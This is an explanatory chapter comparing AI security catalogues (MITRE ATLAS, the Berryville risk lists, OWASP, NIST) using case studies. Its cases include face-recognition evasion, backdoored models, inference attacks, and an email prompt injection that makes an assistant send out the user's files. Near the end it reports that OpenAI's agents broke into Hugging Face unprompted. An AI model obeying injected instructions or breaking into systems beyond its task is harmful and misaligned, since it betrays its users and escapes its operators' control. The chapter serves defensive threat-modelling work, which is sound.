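The attack on the purchasing agent was hard to file under one OWASP entry because it had several steps. MITRE ATLAS describes attacks as sequences of steps, so an analyst does not have to choose a single label. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, describes ATLAS in a fact sheet as a knowledge base of attacker behaviour (MITRE, 2023). ATLAS draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to test it.

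### How the catalogue works

MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the public files behind the website, contain four main kinds of entry.

- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a system.
- A technique is a way of achieving it, such as fooling a model that guards the entrance. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a security measure that can stop a technique from working.
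- A case study describes one attack or exercise as a series of steps, each with its tactic and technique.

On the website, the tactics are the column headings of a table called a matrix, and each tactic's techniques are listed below it. The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact.

This layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what attackers do in ordinary computer networks. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, 14 of the 16 tactics also come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI Model Access (finding a way to use or query the model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing the attack on it). Training a substitute model, as Biggio and Roli's grey-box attacker does, is an example of staging. ATLAS includes the borrowed tactics because someone who wants to steal a model file usually has to get through the same network as someone stealing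 other data.

MITRE has to keep the material ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK up to date. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) announced a project with industry to expand ATLAS, and one aim was to align the techniques with the latest version of ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK also list AI-focused techniques among the additions in October, which makes the boundary between the two catalogues less clear.

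The latest ATLAS version with available counts is 2026.05, which MITRE (2026) last modified on 27 May. ATLAS has grown quickly since version 5.0.0, whose counts appear in MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

| | 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 2026.05 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The newer figure for mitigations comes from EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. EC-Council also counts 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0 had 46 sub-techniques.

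Much of the new material came from the industry project. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The 16 participating organisations included banks, a hospital company and several security firms.

### The matrix of 2020

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with help from 11 other organisations. Microsoft (2020) had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts tended to regard attacks on these systems as a problem for the future. Many analysts already used ATT&CK, so the partners copied its structure so that they would not have to learn a new one.

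The partners filled the first version with attacks they had found to work against systems in commercial use. In an interview published by MITRE, its research director Mikel Rodriguez said that people who try to imagine every possible attack will "never get anywhere". The Berkeley group had taken almost the opposite approach with its three axes. Charles Clancy, then head of MITRE Labs, added that people often overstate the risks of AI and that AI is not usually the first route attackers try.

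Microsoft had also learned from its own work that attackers combine attacks on models with familiar methods such as phishing, and that they stole models as a step towards evasion. NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, which fits an attacker who wants the company's secrets. But when an attacker uses the stolen copy to find inputs that fool the original, recording only "extraction" leaves out the purpose of the theft. In ATLAS, an analyst can record both the extraction and the evasion.

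### The camera attack on a tax office

One ATLAS case study describes how two people in China defeated the face recognition service that protected Shanghai's tax system. The entry for the case in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, dates the start of the scheme to 2018 and credits the report to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. The attack had five main stages.

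1. The attackers customised a cheap phone so that it could supply a fake video feed, as slides by MITRE (2024) explain. The tactic is Resource Development and the technique is Consumer Hardware. Attackers who own the device control it completely, and it can be hard to trace.
2. They made crude videos of a face performing movements such as turning the head. This was also preparation.
3. They presented a video to the tax office's service through a virtual camera app. The tactic is AI Model Access. They reached the model through the service that contained it and did not need a copy of the model file.
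4. The service accepted the video, and the attackers entered the tax system under someone else's identity. The tactic is Initial Access and the technique is Evade AI Model.
5. They sent invoices to supposed clients from a shell company. The tactic is Impact and the technique is Financial Harm.

MITRE puts the loss at more than $77 million, but accounts differ on who lost the money. In its slides, MITRE describes the money as stolen from the tax authority, while AVID describes it as collected through the false-invoice scheme. A company using the case to estimate its own possible losses would need to know which account is right.

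Only the fourth stage is an attack on machine learning in the narrow sense. NIST's taxonomy would classify it as evasion and would not cover the phone or the invoices. But the tax office could also have stopped the fraud at those points, for example by checking that the video came from a real camera or by looking more closely at invoices from a new company.

The Shanghai case also shows that attackers need not follow the matrix from left to right. Initial Access is near the left, but the Shanghai attackers gained it through evasion, and it is the seventh of eight steps in the copy of the case on PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS data. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Initial Access came much earlier, when Microsoft's red team attacked the company's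 own Azure service. The testers read Microsoft's publications about its models and then entered the internal network with valid accounts. They found the model and its training data, copied both, and used them to prepare misleading inputs. Evasion came last, when they tried the inputs on the live service and disrupted it.

### How an entry gets in

Anyone can report an incident through a public website that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) launched that September. Companies may not want customers to know about a successful attack, so MITRE removes identifying details and shares the data with trusted contributors. Some of the evidence may therefore never appear in the public catalogue.

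Security companies also contribute to ATLAS. The additions on AI agents in September 2025 came from work with Zenity, which sells protection for agents. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that in December MITRE published a scenario from the red team of iProov, a biometrics firm. The testers used face-swap software and a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check under a false identity. Their method resembles the Shanghai attack of seven years earlier, but they carried it out in a test environment. Such firms know the attacks well, but they also have a commercial reason to publicise the ones their products address.

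CyberDefenders and EC-Council describe all 57 case studies as real or real-world, which could mislead readers because some are exercises like iProov's. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has also given each technique one of three maturity levels, based on the evidence for it.

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
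- Realized: attackers have used it in a real incident.

The technique Consumer Hardware is "realized", and PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware* cites the Shanghai case for it. Using objects such as laser pointers to interfere with sensors is only "demonstrated", and PromptRiskDB lists a test in which MITRE's own red team fooled a face identification system.

These levels show whether anyone has used a technique outside research, which NIST's index does not. They don't show how often, because a single incident is enough to make a technique "realized". PromptRiskDB assigns its own priority scores, 40 for Consumer Hardware and 30 for the sensor technique. These would be an odd guide to spending, because no company can stop criminals from buying phones. The page lists no defences against Consumer Hardware.

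Waiting for evidence of use makes a catalogue slow to add techniques. Somebody has to carry out the attack, the victim has to notice and report it, and an editor has to write it up. Some attacks will never be written up. If a rival copies a model by sending it ordinary queries, for example, the owner may never find out. MITRE's update schedule used to add to the delay. Its list of updates has no entries between March and October 2024.

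MITRE has since shortened the wait. Cunningham and Dotter report that it now publishes new versions monthly and has produced its first "rapid response" report, a quicker analysis of a new incident. The "feasible" level also helps because it lets MITRE list techniques known only from research, but a larger share of the catalogue may then be techniques no attacker has used. Users who care only about attacks seen in the field can filter out the rest on the website.

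### A search for missing threats

Foundjem and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal looked for what ATLAS had left out. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS (all its case studies at the time), 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms and failures involving AI), and 55 from research papers.

For the papers, the researchers began with 14 well-known studies and used a language model to write a search query. The query returned 4,820 articles, and they drew a random sample of 300. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted from the sample the attackers' techniques, the weaknesses they exploited and the stage of development they affected.

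To find incidents, a program searched reports for words such as "attack" and returned 254 results. Only 18 of them involved tactics or techniques listed in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. None of the 12 was among ATLAS's case studies.

The researchers also searched popular machine learning projects on GitHub for discussions of security and found 897 distinct identifiers of known software flaws in 94 projects. The most common problems were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows (writing more data into memory than the space allows). These are mostly ordinary software flaws, as in Ayala and Garcia's study of bug bounties.

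Foundjem and colleagues conclude that ATLAS lacked several threats, including the theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces, the leakage of memorised training data, and automated jailbreaks. They also name a newer method in which the attacker repeatedly asks a model to compare two candidate prompts and uses the model's choices to improve the attack.

The evidence for gaps in ATLAS is weaker than the totals suggest, because the filter kept only incidents whose tactics or techniques were already in ATLAS or ATT&CK. It would have excluded an incident with a completely new technique. The 12 incidents that passed are case studies missing from ATLAS, but they can't show that any technique is missing.

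ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so one of the incidents they analysed, Tek Fog, does not clearly belong in it. Tek Fog is an app that reportedly spread political propaganda in India through fake and hijacked accounts. The researchers suggest that it may have used a language model to write messages, but even then its operators would have been using AI against people.

The comparison with threats from research papers has a different problem. The 26 items from ATLAS are whole attacks, while the 55 from the literature are techniques. ATLAS already had 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques when the researchers collected their data, so some of the supposed gaps may be new uses of these. For example, the researchers match model extraction to an ATLAS technique elsewhere in the paper, so the theft of a language model seems to be a missing example of an existing technique.

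A random sample of 300 articles can give a fair estimate of how common a well-known attack is in the literature, but it can easily miss a rare one. If only 10 of the 4,820 articles described a certain threat, the chance that the sample included none of them would be about (1 − 300/4,820)^10, or 53%.

It is also hard to judge how accurately the language model extracted threats from research papers, because the researchers' test covered a different task, the automatic sorting of software flaws. On 200 examples with human labels, adding GPT-4o as a second check raised the score from 0.71 to 0.87 out of 1. The score is an average over eight classes of how complete and correct the labels were. The paper also gives the number of software projects as 854, but the 834 from GitHub and 11 from a Python security database add up to 845.

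Even so, the study's 12 incidents are leads for new MITRE case studies. A repeat of the study would need to start from the current catalogue, which has more than twice as many case studies as the version the study used.

### Threat modelling and red teaming

ATLAS doesn't rank its 101 techniques by importance, so a manager can't treat the first ten as a priority list. It also doesn't sort attacks by fixed properties, as a research taxonomy does. Buying a phone and fooling a model both count as techniques because attackers do them, though they have little else in common. The categories can also overlap. For example, Evade AI Model was a way in at the tax office and the cause of the harm at Microsoft. Two analysts might also divide the same attack into different numbers of steps.

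These faults matter less when people use the catalogue for threat modelling, in which a team goes through a system's design and works out how somebody might attack it. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends that teams assess ATLAS for this purpose, having found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or just tick boxes.

The bank with the fraud-detection model could start from the harm, Financial Harm under the Impact tactic, and work backwards. A gang has to get payments past the model to cause that harm. It needs to make trial payments, a form of AI Model Access, to learn which ones pass, and it must first obtain stolen card numbers. The bank can do little about the stolen numbers, but its caps on attempts and daily spending apply to the later steps. ATLAS helps the team find such a path but does not give the probability that anyone will take it.

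Red teams can repeat the steps of an attack from the case studies on their own system and check which ones the security staff notice. MITRE automated part of this work in early 2023 by releasing two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, that add ATLAS techniques to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks. The industry project later wrote playbooks for prompt injection against a company's chatbot, in which testers can swap one language model for another. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter wrote that MITRE planned to publish the code.

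A company that passes such a test knows it can withstand the scripted attacks, but its testers still need methods like Biggio and Roli's to look for attacks that nobody has reported yet.

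## The Berryville list of design risks

In January 2019, Gary McGraw, who had written several books on software security, co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia. MITRE builds its catalogue from what attackers have done, but McGraw's group started from how developers build a learning system and asked what could go wrong in each part, with or without an attacker. In August 2019, McGraw and Bonett (2019) wrote in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* that they wanted to categorise the security risks that machine learning introduces at the design level. Five months later, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) listed 78 risks.

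### Nine components

The analysis covers a generic system with nine components and the flow of information between them. An assembly step cleans and formats raw data from the world into datasets for training, validation and testing. A learning algorithm fits a model to the training set, and an evaluation step checks the result. Once the model is in service, an inference algorithm applies it to new inputs and produces outputs.

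The counts in the table come from slides by McGraw (2023), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*.

| Component | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 13 | Copyrighted material gets into the data |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | Converting Spanish text to a simpler character set removes the accents |
| Datasets | 7 | The test data are too similar to the training data |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | The algorithm relies on numbers that are not really random |
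| Evaluation | 7 | Someone arranges the test data to make the results look good |
| Inputs | 5 | The system's own output comes back as input |
| Model | 5 | A downloaded model contains hidden behaviour |
| Inference algorithm | 5 | Confidence scores help an attacker to adjust an input |
| Outputs | 7 | Someone changes an answer on its way to the user |
| Whole system | 10 | Staff ignore the system because it raises too many alarms |

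The 2020 document actually prints 79 risks, because two of those under the inference algorithm share the number 3.

A team is supposed to match its system to the nine components and then go through the risks under each. McGraw and colleagues did the matching for Google's translation software. Its raw data, for example, included Wikipedia articles and news, which the assembly step arranged into pairs of sentences in two languages. The researchers admit that the full list is dauntingly long, but they meant it as a reference for people analysing a particular system.

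The number of risks listed under a component does not measure its importance. The learning algorithm has 11 listed risks, yet McGraw and colleagues consider it a far smaller security risk than the data.

### The top ten and OWASP's similar names

McGraw and colleagues also picked the ten risks they considered most important.

1. Adversarial examples: malicious inputs fool the model. This is evasion.
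2. Data poisoning: an attacker manipulates the training data.
3. Online system manipulation: an attacker gradually retrains a model that keeps learning while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: a team builds on an existing model that is compromised or unsuitable.
5. Data confidentiality: sensitive training data leak out through the finished model.
6. Data trustworthiness: the data are unsuitable, unreliable or easy to tamper with.
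7. Reproducibility: nobody can obtain the same result again.
8. Overfitting: the model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.
9. Encoding integrity: the way engineers prepare the data distorts what the model learns.
10. Output integrity: an attacker changes the model's answers before anyone uses them.

The order reflects the group's judgement, and the document has no scores to support it. Adversarial examples come first, even though McGraw and colleagues complain that these examples get so much attention that people overlook all the other risks.

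Three of the names reappear in OWASP's 2023 draft, as ML02 (data poisoning attack), ML07 (transfer learning attack) and ML09 (output integrity attack). Data poisoning is the usual name for a well-known attack, so that match is weak evidence of borrowing. The output entries describe the same attack, in which someone gets between the model and whoever relies on it. Berryville's transfer entry concerns a team that unknowingly builds on a bad model, while in OWASP's scenario the attacker trains a model and transfers what it has learned to the victim's system. "Transfer learning" is also a standard term that two groups could choose independently. OWASP's entries cite no sources, so there is no documented evidence that its volunteers took the names from Berryville.

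The two lists differ more clearly on risks that don't involve an attacker. All ten OWASP entries describe attacks, whereas the Berryville list includes poor reproducibility and overfitting, which well-meaning engineers usually cause. In his slides, McGraw cites such risks as a reason to call the field "machine learning security" rather than "adversarial machine learning".

### How honest mistakes become security problems

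Machine learning results are often hard to reproduce. Researchers leave important details out of their reports, and the same training process can give very different results on another graphics processor, even one with the same specification. McGraw and colleagues add that academics tend to adjust their own system until it beats an older one that they have not adjusted. Even without any intent to harm, these problems lead people to trust the system more than they should and check its answers less, so an attack on it is more likely to go unnoticed.

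Poor reproducibility can also hide poisoning. Suppose the bank trains its fraud model three times on the same data, and the three versions catch 96%, 92% and 89% of the fraud in a test set. The next month's version catches 90%. That is within the usual range, so the bank has no reason to investigate, even if a gang has poisoned the new data. If the three earlier versions had all caught between 95% and 96%, the drop to 90% would have been a warning.

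Data that a team can't trust cause a different kind of problem. Suppose a company wants a model to spot forged identity cards. Its pictures of genuine cards come from scanners in its branches, and its pictures of forgeries come from phones. Each picture file records the device that made it, and the model learns to rely on that record instead of the card. McGraw and colleagues give a similar example, in which all the dogs in a dataset are in high-quality stock photographs and most of the cats are in Facebook memes.

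The forgery model does very well in tests because the test pictures come from the same two sources. But a forger who discovers the flaw can get any card accepted by changing one field in a file. Nobody tampered with the training data, and the attack requires no knowledge of machine learning.

### The case against patching known attacks

McGraw and colleagues think lists of attacks encourage developers to repeat a mistake from the early days of software security. In the 1990s, hackers kept publishing flaws in everyday programs, and vendors fixed them one at a time. Finding and fixing so many bugs seemed like progress, so few people asked why programmers kept producing them. The group calls this "penetrate and patch" and saw the same pattern in machine learning, where researchers demonstrated a spectacular attack, the press covered it, and everyone moved on to the next.

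In the forged identity card example, a patch can miss the underlying problem. Once the company learns of the trick, it can delete the device record from every file and retrain the model. But the model may then rely on image sharpness, which also differs between scanners and phones, and a forger with access to a scanner can exploit that too. To fix the problem, the company has to change the design by collecting genuine and forged cards in the same way.

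Some design choices carry risk either way. An attacker can use a model's confidence scores to improve an attack, but without them honest users may rely on answers that are little better than guesses. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to decide whether to report the scores based on how sensitive the predictions are and how much they trust the users.

In an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, an association for computing researchers, McGraw said that "you cannot pen test your way to security". (A penetration test, or pen test, is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission.) He accused NIST of collecting attacks in the belief that a system is secure if it withstands them all. This is unfair to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, at least in its 2025 edition, which was not meant to be exhaustive. McGraw's warning applies better to a company that runs a fixed set of tests and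 treats a pass as a guarantee.

The Berryville group also classifies attacks. Its six categories combine what an attack does (manipulate the system or extract information from it) with what it targets (the data, the inputs or the model). McGraw and colleagues define an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks, so removing one risk may stop several attacks.

Attacks can also reveal weaknesses that a design review would miss. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences against evasion that presumably looked sound to their designers. A team that changes its design still needs somebody to attack the new version.

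OWASP has since moved closer to McGraw's position. Its 2026 advice to limit what a language model can do after an injection succeeds concerns design, and it applies whichever injection the attacker uses.

### Harder to test, rank and assign

Adam Shostack (2020) gave an early response in *Threat Model Thursday*, a series of posts reviewing published threat models. He welcomed the analysis as an important step but found the 78 risks hard to use. Some overlap, and he could not tell, for example, whether some problems belonged under "data confidentiality" or "storage". The risks also differ in kind. Some are things an attacker could do, some are things that could go wrong, and some are consequences, such as legal trouble.

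Shostack regarded these as usability problems, not fatal flaws. He suggested testing how well the document works for its intended readers, and expected it to suit specialists in machine learning security better than ordinary engineers or security staff. He also asked when a team should use each list. STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat, can guide a single meeting, but he thought going through 78 risks would be a much longer project. He concluded that the document was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one.

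A team that wants to act on the list has three further difficulties.

Testing is harder because many of the risks have no clear pass or fail. A tester can try an evasion attack on the fraud model and see whether the payment goes through. "Inscrutability", the risk of using a model that nobody understands, has no such test. Some design risks become testable if the team sets a limit. The bank could require that three training runs on the same data differ by no more than one percentage point, though it would have to choose that figure itself.

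Ranking the risks is harder because the document doesn't estimate how likely each one is or how much harm it would do. Its "risks" are mostly weaknesses or things that might go wrong, and each company has to judge how much they matter for its own system. McGraw and colleagues advise dealing with one or two major problems first, then the rest in order of severity. Incident reports can help a company judge the severity of a known attack, but it usually has nothing similar for a badly assembled dataset.

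Responsibility for these risks is also difficult to assign. The notes to McGraw's slides raise but don't answer the questions of who in an organisation should watch for adversarial examples and whether its data scientists even consider bad actors. The head of the fraud-model team could be responsible for the limit on training runs, but nobody can own risks such as a misbehaving model eroding trust in the whole discipline.

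McGraw and colleagues list controls for most components but none for outputs, even though output integrity is one of their top ten risks. Reproducibility has no control of its own either, though their advice to keep datasets under version control and record the reasons for each training setting would help.

### Risks inside the vendor's model

The institute published a second analysis, of large language models, on 24 January 2024. It adapts the original 78 risks and identifies 81, again with a top ten, according to the institute's publications page, *BIML Results*.

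Recursive pollution ranks first in the Berryville top ten. It occurs when language models produce false statements, people post those statements online, and developers collect them as training data for later models. The 2020 list already included a version of this risk and gave the example of Google's translation system, which was rumoured to have trained on its own translations. Recursive pollution can happen without an attacker, unlike prompt injection, which OWASP has put first in every edition of its list for language models. The Berryville top ten covers similar attacks under "prompt manipulation".

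The analysis attributes 23 of the 81 risks, or 28%, to what it calls the black box. These risks come from decisions the vendor makes before releasing the model, such as where to get the training text, how to clean it and how to fine-tune the result. Dark Reading (2024) reports that customers usually know little about these decisions, and that vendors check the data only superficially because there is so much of it. On a podcast covered in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw said that users therefore have little ability to manage the risks. Downloading a model's parameters does not necessarily help, because a vendor can publish them without revealing the training data.

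The vendor is the obvious owner of the 23 black-box risks, but the customer suffers much of the harm. The institute therefore wants governments to regulate the underlying models before the products built on them, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*. McGraw compared the idea to the list of ingredients on a can of food. He told Farrow that such a list would give buyers some idea of what they were getting but would not explain how the model works.

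Disclosure would not make these models reproducible either. McGraw pointed out that researchers can't train two large models just to compare them, because that would cost more than $100 million. The bank's three training runs are affordable only for small models.

### Measuring whether a design is secure

The institute does not appear to have revised either list since 2024. Its May 2026 paper, which it announced in *No Security Meter for AI* (Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, 2026), is about measurement. It compares AI security today to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration tests. The institute thinks prompt injection and red teaming now get the same kind of attention.

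The paper argues that benchmark scores can't show whether an AI system is secure. The announcement cites research from Berkeley in which systems got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. McGraw also told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks tend to measure how well a model performs security tasks, not how secure the model is. A model that is good at finding flaws in other people's code may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

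The institute would prefer to assess how companies work, as the software industry does with the Building Security In Maturity Model, which records the security practices companies follow. This approach would not measure security directly, as the institute acknowledges in the paper, because a company can follow every recommended practice and still suffer a serious attack. The lack of a security measure also makes the argument about attack lists hard to settle, since McGraw can't easily show that teams that study their designs build safer systems than teams that fix known exploits.

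## What each scheme covers and leaves out

Trying to classify the same few cases under each scheme is an easy way to test what it covers, although nobody can yet measure which scheme leads to the safest systems. The six cases below range from a well-known attack on a vision model to an incident with no attacker.

- Road sign: someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a car's vision model reads it as a speed-limit sign.
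- Poisoned model: a company builds a chatbot on a language model from a public hub, a website where people share models. Whoever uploaded the model had put a backdoor in it.
- Medical data: an outsider queries a hospital's diagnostic model to find out whether a certain patient was in its training data. Everyone in the data had a rare disease.
- Email: hidden text in an email tells an office assistant built on a language model to send its user's files to a stranger.
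- Stolen password: an intruder logs in as an employee and copies the file containing a model's parameters.
- Agents: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them.

The table gives the closest entries under each scheme's own definitions. It omits the prefix from the NIST identifiers, and the Berryville column refers to the 2020 top ten except where it gives another year. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, matched most of the ATLAS techniques in the table to the same kinds of attack.

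| Case | NIST | OWASP machine learning | OWASP LLM (2026) | OWASP agentic | ATLAS | Berryville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | Evasion (.022) or black-box evasion (.025) | Input manipulation (ML01) | None | None | Evade AI Model | Adversarial examples |
| Poisoned model | Model poisoning (.051), backdoor poisoning (.023) | Supply chain (ML06), transfer learning (ML07), model poisoning (ML10) | Supply chain, data and model poisoning | Supply chain (ASI04), if an agent uses the model | Supply chain compromise, publishing poisoned models | Transfer learning attack |
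| Medical data | Membership inference (.033) | Membership inference (ML04) | Sensitive information disclosure, if it is a language model | None | Inferring training data membership | Data confidentiality |
| Email | Indirect prompt injection (.015), compromising connected resources (.039) | None | Prompt injection, excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure | Goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02) | LLM prompt injection, then exfiltration | Prompt manipulation (2024) |
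| Stolen password | None | Model theft (ML05) | None that clearly fits | None | Initial access with a valid account, then exfiltration | None |
| Agents | None | None | Excessive agency | Rogue agents (ASI10) | Some steps, if the agents count as the attacker | None |

### Cases that are hard to place

NIST has two identifiers for the road sign attack, and which one applies depends on what the attacker knew about the model. Someone who finds the sign can't tell whether the attacker calculated the pattern from the model's parameters or tried patterns until one worked. Kiribuchi and colleagues avoid this problem by using one class for both methods.

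The classification also depends on what the stickers show. If they spell out an instruction and the car uses a language model that reads images, the attack is prompt injection, which is on OWASP's LLM list. No entry on that list clearly fits stickers that form a meaningless pattern and confuse the same model, even though the car makes the same mistake.

A downloaded model can be "poisoned" with a backdoor in its parameters or with a program in its file that runs when someone opens it. Scanning the file may reveal the program, but Vassilev and colleagues write that detecting a backdoor needs new methods, and that some backdoors survive the buyer's own fine-tuning. ATLAS has separate techniques for unsafe files and poisoned models. Kiribuchi and colleagues class the unsafe file as "code injection" and find no match for it in NIST's taxonomy. That finding is debatable, because NIST's description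 of supply chain model poisoning includes models that suppliers have "poisoned with malicious code".

Most schemes need several entries to cover the email, for the same reasons as with the support-ticket attack. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an email that tells the assistant to send copies of the message to everyone in the user's address book. They discuss this self-spreading attack under integrity, while leaking files is a privacy attack, so one email could violate both integrity and privacy.

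The stolen password is the clearest gap in the NIST column. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary security taxonomies and describes model extraction as learning about a model by submitting queries. But its section on extraction also covers Rowhammer, a hardware attack that repeatedly accesses memory until neighbouring bits change. Both Rowhammer and a stolen password can give the attacker the model's parameters, so it is hard to see why a taxonomy of attacks on learning should include only Rowhammer.

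Kiribuchi and colleagues also leave out theft through unauthorised access, because they assume that ordinary security measures are already in place. A team that relied on either document might prepare for an attacker who sends 100,000 suspicious queries but overlook one who logs in with an employee's password. OWASP's machine learning list covers this kind of theft, and the first edition of its LLM list also had an entry for model theft. The current edition covers model extraction under unbounded consumption, a category that fits theft through queries better than theft through unauthorised access.

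### Different kinds of inference

Research taxonomies distinguish several things an outsider might learn about a model's training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues list six, which the hospital example can illustrate.

- Membership inference: whether Anna's record was in the data.
- Attribute inference: a missing detail about Anna, such as a gene variant, when the attacker already knows her age and sex.
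- Property inference: a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients who smoke.
- Model inversion: a typical example of a class, such as a scan that looks like those of patients with the disease.
- Data reconstruction: one particular patient's scan, worked out from the model's internal values.
- Data extraction: a passage of training text that a generative model repeats word for word.

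NIST's index has separate identifiers for membership inference, property inference and data extraction. Kiribuchi and colleagues match the other three attacks to NIST's entry for reconstruction. Of these attacks, OWASP's machine learning list includes only inversion and membership inference. OWASP's LLM list puts any such leak under "sensitive information disclosure", and the Berryville top ten has a similarly broad category, "data confidentiality".

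In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker compares the model's error on Anna's record with its average error on the training data, and guesses that her record was in the data if the error on it is lower. Property inference doesn't require a particular person's record. In one method, the attacker trains many models, some on datasets with the property and some on datasets without it, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. The attacker applies the classifier to the hospital's model to guess whether the hospital's data have the property.

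The difference affects the choice of defence. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about one person, but the limit is weaker for a group. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one patient's record, as in the earlier example. For two datasets that differ in 100 records, the factor is e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. An attacker may therefore learn whether the data contain 100 more smokers, even though each patient is well protected. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to prevent property inference.

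A hospital that used only a broad entry such as "sensitive information disclosure" could add differential privacy and assume it had dealt with every risk under that entry. Merging attacks into one entry does less harm when the same controls work against each of them. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend similar measures against membership inference and attribute inference, including differential privacy and training methods that reduce memorisation.

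### Risks that need no attack on learning

OWASP's lists include supply chain problems, excessive permissions, high costs and misinformation, which can all cause harm without anyone attacking the way a model learns. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy that the shop has to honour, the case belongs under misinformation on the LLM list, even though nobody attacked the chatbot. A badly written script that sends the chatbot a million questions overnight would fit under unbounded consumption.

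The NIST taxonomy excludes failures caused by design flaws, such as inaccuracy, when no adversary is involved. It covers the supply chain but concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, such as dataset poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that other supply chain risks are also critical. These exclusions suit a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, since other documents already cover ordinary software, but they are less convenient for a shop that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes whatever their cause.

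Berryville's analysis covers mistakes such as overfitting and poor reproducibility, but its top ten has no entry for an assistant with too many permissions. OWASP's LLM list covers excessive permissions but not overfitting, so a team that builds its own model and connects it to company data would need both.

### An incident without an attacker

OpenAI's agents fall outside NIST's taxonomy because NIST defines a violation of availability or integrity as deliberate interference with an AI system. The OWASP machine learning list excludes them too, since all its entries describe attacks. An analyst could record the agents' actions in ATLAS by treating the agents as the attacker, but ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and these agents were AI systems attacking someone else.

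Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack requires an attacker and an unauthorised result. Hugging Face had not authorised the break-in, so the result was unauthorised. The definition doesn't settle whether a program that nobody told to break in can be an attacker. Howard and Longstaff were writing in 1998 about people who broke into computers, and had little reason to consider that question.

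The best classification also depends on which company is using it. For Hugging Face, the incident was an intrusion, so a catalogue of ordinary network attacks such as ATT&CK would help its staff record the steps and look for weaknesses. For OpenAI, the problem was the behaviour of its own agents. "Rogue agents" describes that behaviour, while "excessive agency" names a possible cause, that the agents had more access or freedom than their work required.

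An organisation that recorded incidents only by NIST identifier would have no identifier for this incident and would omit it from later counts. One remedy is to record what happened separately from who or what started it, such as an outsider, an employee, a user who made a mistake, or the system itself. The organisation could then keep NIST's identifiers for attacks and still record other incidents.

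### Why entries rarely match one to one

Kiribuchi and colleagues, who work at Japan's AI Safety Institute and the government-backed agency that houses it, wrote their guide for people without specialist knowledge of AI security. They collected attacks from earlier surveys and schemes and from recent conference papers, and located each one on a diagram of a typical AI system. They grouped the attacks into eleven types and linked these to eleven kinds of damage, such as leaked training data or wasted computing power.

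The guide sorts attacks by technical method, on the grounds that NIST's sorting by objective causes repetition. It has 16 classes of attack, counting the six kinds of inference separately. Only membership inference, property inference and energy-latency attacks correspond one to one with a NIST identifier. Data poisoning corresponds to five identifiers and prompt injection to six.

Two classes, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, have no NIST match. In adversarial fine-tuning, an attacker trains a finished model further to remove its refusals or to make it reveal training data. Some vendors let customers fine-tune models through an online service, so the attacker may not need the model file. NIST's text describes both uses of fine-tuning, but its index doesn't list adversarial fine-tuning.

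Kiribuchi and colleagues found five attacks with no match in ATLAS: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer. They found a technique for model extraction in ATLAS, although Foundjem and colleagues listed the theft of commercial language models as missing. ATLAS has grown since both studies, so some of these gaps may have closed.

Similar names can also refer to different attacks. In the Japanese guide, "prompt stealing" means working out the prompt behind a generated image from the image itself. A company that sells such images might want to keep its prompts secret. ATLAS has a technique for extracting a language model's system prompt, which Kiribuchi and colleagues match to prompt injection rather than prompt stealing.

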